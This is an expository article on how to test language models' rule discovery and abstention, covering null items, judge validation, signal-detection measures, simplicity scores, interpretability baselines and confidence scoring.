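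Checking a rule against held-out terms catches many accidental fits, but a wrong rule can still predict one term of a matched null item. In the 200-item set, the null partner of 7, 15, 23, 31, 39, 47 has the same eighth term, 63, so a model that said "add about 8 each time" would predict that term correctly. A rule should therefore have to predict both held-out terms.

### How well did the number-series judge do?

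Ishikawa and colleagues graded the 21 answers themselves, then tested five models as judges on the same answers and chose o3. Its grades matched theirs exactly on 17 answers (81%), while the other four models matched on 14 or 15. Three of o3's four mismatches were between the two grades for a correct explanation, which both count as successes, so o3 made only one error about whether an answer was acceptable.

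The error was o3's rejection of Gemini's Fibonacci rule, which o4-mini and Llama 3.3 also rejected. The first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers are 1, 3 and 34, so the rule correctly gives 85, 1, 3, 34, 1. The three models may have used a list that starts with 0, where the numbers in those positions are 0, 2 and 21. The judge's prompt also revealed how the series had been generated. A judge told that a series is random may reject a rule for it too readily, so a safer design would leave this information out and check equivalence in a separate step.

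The researchers write that o3 made the fewest errors on acceptability, but by their published grades o3 and Gemini each made only one. Gemini accepted o4-mini's claim that 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 alternates, after the 2, between multiples of three and squares of odd numbers, even though the squares 9 and 25 are adjacent. O3's lead therefore came from better distinguishing the two kinds of correct explanation, which doesn't affect the success rates.

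Twenty-one answers are too few to measure a judge's accuracy well. O3 rejected all eight unacceptable answers, but a judge that catches only 63% of unacceptable answers would have about a 2.5% chance of doing the same. It accepted 12 of the 13 acceptable answers, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 99.8%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the answers came from only four series and the researchers left out vague or very similar ones. Most of the acceptable answers were also easy to grade. Only three were of the hardest kind, invented rules that happened to fit a random series, and o3 accepted two of those.

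The trial does support the researchers' more modest claim that the method captures general trends. The judge's errors also affect some measures more than others. Rejecting the Fibonacci rule, for example, misclassifies an accidental fit as a contradicted rule. This changes the contradicted-rule rate but not the false-rule rate, because Gemini stated a rule either way. To measure the false-rule rate, a judge only has to recognise statements that a series is random, and o3 recognised all three in the trial.

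A better validation would draw answers at random from the test, including vague ones. Two people would grade them without knowing which items are null or how the judge graded them. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, it takes about 140 acceptable and 140 unacceptable answers to measure its accuracy on each to within 5 percentage points.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the designer knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can correct the results. Suppose that the judge is looking for contradicted rules. Its sensitivity is the share of contradicted rules that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is then

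observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of answers as containing contradicted rules, the true rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Among 1,000 answers, about 59 would contain contradicted rules, and the judge would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the other 941. Nearly half of the 100 flagged answers would be false alarms, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

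When the true rate is low, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. The same observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 11.1% if the specificity were 1.00, but zero if it were 0.90, because false alarms would then account for everything the judge flagged. An observed rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative estimate, which means the error estimates are wrong or chance has lowered the observed rate.

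The same calculation shows how uncertain the number-series results are. Under the original prompt, o3 as judge rejected 48% of its own answers to the random series. Correcting this rate with the trial's figures of 8 out of 8 and 12 out of 13 gives 44%. But if each figure could lie anywhere in its confidence interval, the corrected rate ranges from 19% to 76%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model's answers, correcting for them changes the size of the differences but not the order of the models, so o3 and Llama 3.3 would still differ. This assumption can fail if one model writes more elaborate rules than another or if the judge grades its own answers. The designer should measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of item.

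### Applying a rule and stating it

A model may classify new cases correctly and still state the wrong rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, measured both the classifications and the stated rules. They adapted an experiment in which people learn the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from labelled objects. The objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. For each rule, the model sees 25 sets of one to five objects and predicts which objects in the next set are wudsy before seeing the correct labels.

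Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, for example "blue or small". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, for example "the same shape as a yellow object". In one experiment, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to state its current rule each time before labelling the objects. For all of the simpler rules and a sample of the others, the researchers had GPT-3.5 turn these statements into Python programs, then checked and corrected the programs by hand so that they could run each stated rule on the objects.

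| GPT-4's result | Rules about the object alone | Rules that involve the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the last quarter, without stating a rule | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter, when stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Labels that agreed with the rule it stated | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample) |
| Final rules equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |

On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 got 93.4% of the late labels right but stated an equivalent rule for only 15. The main reason is that an approximate rule is often enough to get most labels right. In one case, the true rule was "circle implies blue", which covers every rectangle, every triangle and the blue circles. GPT-4 stated "rectangle or triangle", which is wrong only for blue circles and matched 93% of the labels.

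GPT-4's labels agreed closely with the rules it stated, which counts against the idea that it had learned the right rule but could not put it into words. However, it labelled more accurately when it did not have to state a rule, so it may have learned something that its stated rules left out. It is hard to tell whether it did, because the two experiments used different prompts. The 44.1% also cannot be compared with a human figure, because the original study did not analyse the rules that people reported.

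The researchers counted a final rule as equivalent if it fitted every label the model had seen. This test is slightly too generous, because a stated rule could be wrong about a kind of object the model never saw and still pass. There are 27 kinds, and if about 75 objects are drawn uniformly at random, one or two kinds will usually be missing. For rules that depend only on an object's own features, a program can easily apply a stricter test by comparing the true rule and the stated rule on all 27 kinds.

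A test of rule discovery should score the stated rule and the model's predictions separately. A model that predicts well but states the wrong rule has probably found an approximation, while one that states the right rule but predicts poorly has trouble applying it. Loo and colleagues included no objects with random labels, so their results do not show what GPT-4 would have said if there had been no rule to find.

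### Scoring simplicity

Some explanations account for all the data but are more complicated than necessary. Ma and colleagues have a language model sort correct answers into three groups: those with flawed reasoning or no valid general rule, those with a rule that works but is too complicated or specific, and those with the simplest general rule. This is informative, but the model doing the sorting can also make mistakes.

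Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, calculate a score for simplicity instead. Their benchmark, INABHYD, describes an invented world and asks the model for hypotheses that explain observations. In the simplest kind of item, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists" and all "rainy", so the best hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. Harder items have several levels of categories and several missing facts.

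The benchmark reports three measures. Weak accuracy requires the hypotheses to explain all the observations. Strong accuracy requires them to match the true hypotheses exactly. The quality score is 0 if any observation remains unexplained, and otherwise it is

quality = (average number of uses per stated hypothesis) / (average number of uses per true hypothesis),

where a "use" is one appearance of the hypothesis in the proofs of the observations. "Dalpists are rainy" helps to prove three observations, so it has three uses. If a model merely repeats the observations ("Amy is rainy", "Pamela is rainy", "Jerry is rainy"), each statement explains only itself and has one use. The model passes on weak accuracy, but its quality score is 1/3.

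Partly redundant answers score in between. In one of the paper's examples, three true hypotheses have three uses each. A model keeps two of them but replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses. The average is 2 instead of 3, so the answer scores 0.67.

To check the score, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate-level science or engineering degrees to choose the best of three candidate explanations for each of 100 questions. The score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing. So the score captures some of what people recognise as quality, beyond a preference for short answers.

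Newer models did better on this benchmark, but even GPT-5.4 and o3 were clearly less accurate at finding the simplest explanation (strong accuracy) than at finding any explanation of the observations (weak accuracy). Strong accuracy also fell faster as the items became more complex. Reporting only weak accuracy would have hidden both differences.

The quality score cannot grade null items, because it divides by the uses of the true hypotheses and a null item has no true hypotheses. To add null items to INABHYD, a designer could compare the stated hypotheses with a plain list of the observations. If the hypotheses explain no more per statement than the list does, the model has found no pattern.

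### High scores for a network that has learned nothing

Researchers also use language models to explain the inner workings of other neural networks, and score these explanations by a form of held-out prediction. An explanation of a neuron might be "responds to dogs". A second model, the simulator, reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new inputs. If the predictions match the real responses, the explanation gets a high score.

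Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that the model that writes an explanation should not also be the simulator. Otherwise, an explanation could score well even if it relied on the model's own misunderstanding, or on a code that no person could read. They also warn against testing explanations only on the inputs that produce the strongest responses. In an image classifier, the 0.2% of images to which a neuron responded most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect on the network's output.

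Even with new inputs, a good score may not mean what it seems to mean. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored explanations for networks that had learned something and for networks with random parameters. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made five versions of each:

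- the normal, trained model;
- a model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word) left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random embedding for every word each time it occurs.

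The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of each version. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time (32 in the main experiments). Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words.

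The researchers picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 70B text in which a feature was active, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, they gave the same model passages with some tokens marked, and it predicted whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

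For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's curve was close to chance. On several other common measures of quality, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activity, the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the control. The researchers found similar results when they repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text, with autoencoders of different sizes, and with five random seeds for the smallest model.

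Many of the explanations for random networks were true. One feature of an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and Llama explained it as concerning the word "papers" in contexts such as academic work and court documents. Even a random network receives the same embedding each time a word occurs, so the autoencoder can recognise the word. The control's scores fell to near chance because it changes the embedding every time.

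Other explanations were so broad that they excluded very little. In a network with random parameters and trained embeddings, one feature was active on the token "lat", as in "latimes". Llama's explanation was common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts".

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have such features. First, text may already be a mixture of many features, only a few of which are present at a time, and a random network may preserve this structure. If the activity is x = Dz plus noise, where z lists the few active features, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz plus noise, which is another mixture of the same features. Second, random networks may make their inputs sparser. In a small experiment, the researchers fed unstructured random numbers into a random network, and its outputs were nearly as easy to describe with a few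 features as those from structured inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

### What the result does and does not imply

Heap and colleagues note that their study does not show that trained networks contain nothing worth explaining, or that sparse autoencoders fail to find what is there. Their data also contain a difference between trained and random networks that does not appear in the average scores. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. One would expect such features if the network had learned something more abstract than individual words.

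Even if the scores are correct, a high average score doesn't show that a network has learned interesting concepts. A feature that responds to "papers" really does respond to "papers", and a random network does carry out a simple computation on its input. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders might be describing this computation faithfully.

The result is also limited to one family of models, one collection of text and one model that both wrote and scored the explanations. Using the same model for both tasks may have inflated the scores of trained and random networks alike. Random networks scored relatively low at the smaller model sizes and closer to trained networks at the larger ones, although the paper also describes the curves for the smallest model as similar.

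Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer networks in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones when the data were chess games. Heap and colleagues point out that individual words are rare and meaningful, and so are easy features to find, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. These results are consistent if random networks score well mainly when the input is already easy to describe.

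### A baseline for explanation scores

An explanation score therefore needs its own null baseline, the score the same procedure gives when what it is meant to detect is absent. The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The control in Heap and colleagues' study removes any stable relation between words and activity, so a score above it shows only that such a relation exists. A claim that a network has learned something requires a higher score than a random network gets.

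For number series, a designer can start by giving the judge each rule with a series other than the one the model wrote it for. A precise rule should nearly always fail this check, but a vacuous one such as "a repeating four-step cycle" would fit any five-term series, which has only four steps. A pass can therefore mean that the rule is vacuous or that the judge accepts too much, and running the rule as code shows which.

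This check would not catch a precise rule that fits its own series by accident. Null items are the right baseline for such accidental fits. Under the original prompt, the judge accepted 64% of o3's rules for the quasi-difference series, but also accepted about a third of its rules for the random series. Some of the 64% may therefore reflect o3's ability to find a rule for almost any series, rather than its ability to find the rule that generated this one.

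## Measuring discrimination, readiness to answer and confidence

Once a judge has sorted the answers, most of what we can learn about a model from the test comes from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of pattern items on which the model claims a rule. The false-rule rate, F, is the share of null items on which it claims one.

Some benchmarks report scores only for cases where the model should decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species of microbe and asked for a classification, with "NA" allowed for unknown species. Llama 3.2 3B classified 92% of the invented species, GPT-5 about 2.5% and the smaller GPT-5-nano only 0.5%. GPT-5-nano may be better at telling real microbes from invented ones, or it may just answer "NA" more readily. Scores on invented names can't distinguish these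 explanations, since a program that always answered "NA" would beat all 57 models.

### d′ and the response criterion

Signal detection theory converts the two rates into one number for discrimination and another for the response criterion. It assumes that every item gives the model some amount of evidence for a rule. For null items this evidence follows a bell curve, and for pattern items it follows a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The model claims a rule whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

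d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-rule rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A model with a negative c claims rules readily, while one with a positive c claims them only on strong evidence.

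z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of rule claims and 1 to the number of items for each kind of item before dividing. With 100 items of each kind, a program that always prints "no pattern" then has a rate of 0.5/101 for both kinds, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of +2.6. A program that always names a rule also has a d′ of 0, but its c is −2.6.

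Ishikawa and colleagues did not calculate these measures, but their published counts make it possible. Take the 100 near-difference series (difference series with one term off by one) as the signal and the 100 random series as the noise, and count every answer that the judge did not grade as "random" as a claim that there is a rule. Under the original prompt, o3 claimed a rule for all 100 near-difference series and for 72 of the random ones. The corrected rates are 100.5/101 = 99.5% and 72.5/101 = 71.8%, so

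d′ = 2.58 − 0.58 = 2.0 and c = −½ (2.58 + 0.58) = −1.6.

When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, o3 claimed a rule for 67 and 13 series. The corrected rates are 66.8% and 13.4%, so

d′ = 0.44 + 1.11 = 1.5 and c = −½ (0.44 − 1.11) = +0.3.

The added sentence moved o3's criterion by 1.9 but its discrimination by only 0.5, and if anything made discrimination worse. So o3's false-rule rate fell from 72% to 13% mainly because the model became more reluctant to claim a rule. The same calculation gives more mixed results across all five models. In each cell, the first figure is for the original prompt and the second is for the prompt that allows for randomness.

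| Model | Rules claimed, near-difference | Rules claimed, random | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 94% | 95% → 17% | 1.0 → 2.5 | −2.1 → −0.3 |
| o3 | 100% → 67% | 72% → 13% | 2.0 → 1.5 | −1.6 → +0.3 |
| o4-mini | 100% → 41% | 86% → 7% | 1.5 → 1.2 | −1.8 → +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 100% | 83% → 70% | 1.6 → 2.1 | −1.8 → −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 14% | 0.0 → 3.6 | −2.6 → −0.8 |

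O4-mini resembles o3. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, both measures changed a great deal. But under the original prompt these two models claimed a rule almost every time, whatever the series, so there was hardly any variation from which to estimate their discrimination. Llama's 0.0 therefore doesn't show whether the model could tell the series apart.

### Why these figures are rough

The same ceiling affects o3. A model with a true hit rate of 97% would still claim a rule for all 100 series about 5% of the time. At that hit rate, o3's original d′ would be 1.3, lower than its d′ under the second prompt. At a true hit rate of 99.9%, its original d′ would be 2.5. These data therefore don't show whether o3's discrimination fell, rose or stayed the same. The conclusion that its criterion shifted is much more secure, because even a hit rate of 97% puts the original c at −1.2.

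The calculation also counts "random" as a miss on a near-difference series, whereas the study counted it as a success. The rule with its exception is the better answer by description length, but the models were not told they would be scored this way.

A hit here means only that the model claimed a rule, whether or not the rule was correct. Under the random-allowing prompt, Llama 3.3 has the highest d′ of the five models, yet the judge accepted only 11 of its 100 rules for the near-difference series. Llama seems to respond to the fact that almost all of these series rise throughout, while the random ones go up and down. If the random-increasing series serve as the noise instead, Llama's d′ drops from 3.6 to 1.6 and o3's from 1.5 to 0.6. Some of that drop is unfair to the models, since "each number is larger than the last" is true of those series. A test should therefore report the share of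 claimed rules that are correct alongside d′. When "random" was allowed, the share of o3's near-difference rules that the judge accepted rose from 64% to 76%, so the rules o3 withheld were worse than average.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three models that had to tell true from false in factual questions. Across 168,000 trials, the widths were unequal for all three models. The slope that measures this inequality ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, whereas equal widths would give 1. With a slope of 0.6, if a model's false-rule rate fell from 72% to 13% while the underlying curves stayed the same, its d′ would appear to rise by about 0.7. A d′ difference of 0.5 between two prompts is therefore hard to interpret when the criterion has moved a long way.

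Asking for a graded answer avoids much of this trouble. The model rates how likely it is that each series has a rule, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen null item. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the evidence for the two kinds of item follows bell curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.86 and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

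Instructions also shift the criterion more than discrimination in other tasks. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the "yes" response. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering. Discrimination depended mostly on the model. The three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, were each tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests, so most of the evidence comes from the ten smaller open models.

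### How many items a test needs

A model that invents no rules for 100 null items could still have an underlying false-rule rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would make no errors on 100 items about one time in 20. Zero errors in n independent items puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 null items without a false rule, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

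The 80 null items in the 200-item set described earlier give a less precise estimate of how often a model invents rules. If a model invents none, the upper limit on its rate is 3.7%. If it invents ten (12.5%), the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 22%. Eighty items are enough to identify a model that invents rules for most random series, but not to rank two good models reliably.

| To find out | Null items needed |
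|---|---|
| Whether the false-rule rate is below 3% (with no false rules observed) | 100 |
| Whether it is below 1% (with no false rules observed) | 300 |
| Which of two models is better, if their true rates are 10% and 20% | 200 for each model |

The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing d′ takes more items, because its error combines the errors of both rates. O3's d′ of 1.5 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.9, and detecting a difference of 0.5 between two models would take around 260 pattern items and 260 null items for each.

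Running the same items again is a tempting shortcut, but the new answers are not independent of the old ones. If a model finds a spurious rule in 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 today, it will probably find one tomorrow as well. With m runs per item and a correlation ρ between answers to the same item, the number of answers is worth

number of answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten null items run ten times each give 100 answers, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 18. If the model always repeats itself, they are worth 10, and a perfect score is then compatible with a true false-rule rate of 26%. Repeats do tell the designer how stable a model's answer to an item is, which is a different question.

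Uncertainty should be calculated by the same logic. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) resampled whole questions 2,000 times, keeping all the answers to each question together, and recalculated the results each time. For the 200-item set, each pattern item would be drawn together with its null partner, because the two share several of their numbers.

### What a stated rule is worth when patterns are rare

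A user who sees a model state a rule wants to know how likely it is that the data contain one. That depends on the hit rate and the false-rule rate, but also on how common patterns are where the data came from. If a share s of the items have a rule, then

probability of a rule, given that the model states one = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F).

The table applies this to o3's uncorrected rates from above.

| Share of null items | Original prompt (H = 100%, F = 72%) | Random-allowing prompt (H = 67%, F = 13%) |
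|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 84% |
| 90% | 13% | 36% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 5% |

In a balanced test, when o3 reports a rule under the second prompt, that is good evidence that the series is not random. If only one series in 100 has a rule, 19 out of 20 such reports are false alarms, even though the model behaves the same way. An analyst who lets a model search hundreds of unrelated columns for trends is probably closer to this case than to the balanced one. Answers of "random" become more reliable as patterns become rarer. Under the second prompt, they are right 73% of the time in the balanced case and over 99% of the time when 99% of the series are random.

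A model can't set a sensible criterion without information about how common patterns are, so the designer may want to state in the prompt what share of the series have one. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a stated share to test whether signal detection theory describes its models well. The models classify texts as written by an AI or a person, and one sentence in the prompt gives the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80%. If the theory fits, changing this share should change c but not d′. The same check would work for number series.

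### Making "cannot tell" worth saying

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They also argue that such scoring rewards guessing during training. They published a later version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

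They propose that the instructions state a confidence level t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. To see why the penalty has this form, suppose that a wrong answer costs k points and that the model's answer has a probability p of being correct. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p)k,

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Setting k/(1 + k) equal to t and solving for k gives k = t/(1 − t). So a threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip) and 90% requires 9.

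Other papers use equivalent forms of this rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the same scale multiplied by 1 − t. Moon's prompts award 1, 0 and t for the same outcomes, which adds t to each score. The best policy is the same in all three, but a model might respond differently to each wording.

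Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that answers when its chance of being correct exceeds a stated threshold t and otherwise says "I don't know". In a test of rule discovery, "no pattern" counts as an answer, not an abstention, so it should earn 1 point on a null item and lose t/(1 − t) points on a pattern item. At a threshold of 75%, a model should state a rule if it is more than 75% sure that the item has that rule, answer "no pattern" if it is more than 75% sure that there is none, and otherwise say "cannot tell". A program that always prints "no pattern" averages −1 point per item on a balanced test at this threshold, which is worse than always abstaining.

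Under the random-allowing prompt, o3 correctly judged whether a rule was present for 154 of the 200 series, or 77%. Scored this way, its answers average +0.54 points at a threshold of 50%, +0.08 at 75% and −1.3 at 90%. At 90%, o3 would have scored higher by saying "cannot tell" every time. O3 had not been told about any penalty, so these scores don't measure how well it follows instructions.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

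Stating a penalty for wrong answers has had little effect in most tests so far. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is over 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly ever abstained at any penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that they mostly got wrong. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

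Moon found that the wording of the offer to abstain matters far more than the stated threshold. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. After he added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

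The models could have applied the threshold and still produced that flat rate, because a model that rates nearly all its answers as more likely wrong than right would abstain at every threshold from 50% upwards. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Without the added line, the models abstained 5.5 points less at the higher threshold. And when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they didn't have to estimate it, their decisions still barely depended on the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means applying it exactly.

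Larger models may do somewhat better. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models in their 2026 paper. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier groups that had difficulty training a single model to follow any stated threshold.

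A high rate of "cannot tell" on a rule-discovery test is weak evidence of caution, since the model may be reacting to an option in the prompt. The designer should run the items at several confidence thresholds and check that the model answers less often as the threshold rises. The designer can also count the items on which a model abstains at a low threshold but answers at a higher one, which a model with settled beliefs would never do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the threshold a model actually uses by fitting a curve that predicts the chance of abstaining from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty.

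### Scoring stated confidence

If models don't apply a threshold reliably, the designer can ask each one for the probability that an item has a rule and apply the threshold afterwards. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome, which is 1 for a pattern item and 0 for a null item, so lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 on a pattern item and 0.81 on a null item.

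The Brier score rewards honesty. If the model really believes that the probability is p, its expected score for stating f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

and since the second term doesn't depend on f, the model does best by stating f = p. A model that states 50% for everything scores exactly 0.25, which makes a useful baseline.

Many studies instead report calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This can be misleading on its own because, as Cacioli points out, it mixes discrimination with a general tendency towards confident or cautious answers. On a balanced test, a model that gives every item a 50% chance of containing a pattern has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't separate pattern items from null items at all. A model that states 90% for every pattern item and 10% for every null item separates them perfectly,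 but has a calibration error of 10 points because its probabilities should have been closer to 100% and 0%. The Brier score correctly ranks the second model higher, with a score of 0.01 against 0.25 for the first, where lower is better.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models tested by Wang and colleagues had Brier scores from 0.33 to 0.79, all worse than the 0.25 a program would get by stating 50% confidence in every answer. These figures support the paper's conclusion, that models can often gauge their own uncertainty but fail to act on it, less well than its discussion suggests. Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence raised their scores under high penalties. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. But none of the ten reached 0, so on these questions the models' stated confidence was too inflated to be worth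 acting on.

### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of items it answers. The designer sorts the answers by confidence, then raises the confidence threshold so that only the most confident answers remain, measuring the risk at each level of coverage. If more confident answers are more likely to be correct, risk falls as coverage shrinks. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practical aim as answering as many questions as possible automatically while keeping the risk of a wrong answer low.

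Moon's results give three points on such a curve. He asked each model, in a new conversation, whether its answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". He then adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when "I abstain" was an allowed reply, averaged over the 12 versions.

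| Threshold | Outside threshold: coverage | Risk | Model decides: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | 8% | 19% |

The outside threshold trades coverage for accuracy as it should, while the models' own decisions about whether to answer do not shift. The outside threshold has a clear advantage only at 50%, where the models were declining many questions worth attempting. This advantage also depends on adjusting the probabilities with similar questions. When Moon adjusted them on one collection of questions and used them on a harder one, the outside threshold at 75% did worse than always abstaining. For number series, the designer should adjust the probabilities on fresh items from the same generator, with the same share of null items.

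On a test that mixes pattern items and null items, a single risk-coverage curve can hide the failure that the null items are meant to detect. A model that is confident only on arithmetic series will show very low risk at 20% coverage, because none of the answers kept at that level are for null items. Plotting separate curves for pattern items and null items shows whether the model is also confident in the rules it invents.

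### An item that could go either way

Sometimes "cannot tell" is correct even for a model that has made no mistakes. O3's rule for 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, two interleaved arithmetic progressions, fits one random series in 198. How likely is it that such a series really came from that rule? The answer depends on how often pattern items use the rule and on the share of null items:

odds of a real rule = (pattern items / null items) × (share of pattern items that use the rule) × 198.

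If there are equal numbers of pattern and null items and one pattern item in 200 uses interleaved progressions, the odds are 198/200, or about even. If one pattern item in ten uses them, the odds are about 20 to 1.

| | 1 in 200 pattern items uses the rule | 1 in 10 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the items are null | 50% | 95% |
| Nine in ten items are null | 10% | 69% |

With a threshold of 75%, the best reply is "cannot tell" in the top left cell, the rule in the top right, "no pattern" in the bottom left and "cannot tell" in the bottom right, although the five numbers are the same in all four. O3 had no information about which cell applied, so stating the rule without reservation was overconfident unless it had reason to treat such rules as common. A sixth term would remove most of the doubt. If it were 72, as the rule predicts, the 50% in the top left cell would rise to 99.5%.

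The factor of 198 is an example of what psychologists call the size principle. A rule that allows few possibilities gives each of them a higher probability, so when the data fit a narrow rule, they count in its favour. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether language models reason like this. They used the number game, in which a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 by some hidden rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce others. If the program has produced 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "even numbers" or "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers in the range but only 7 powers of two. If each example is an independent random draw from the numbers that obey the rule, a rule with |h| members produces n given examples with probability

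1 / |h|ⁿ.

The single number 2 therefore favours powers of two over even numbers by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, and all three numbers together favour them by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. It would be a suspicious coincidence for a program that prints any even number to print only powers of two.

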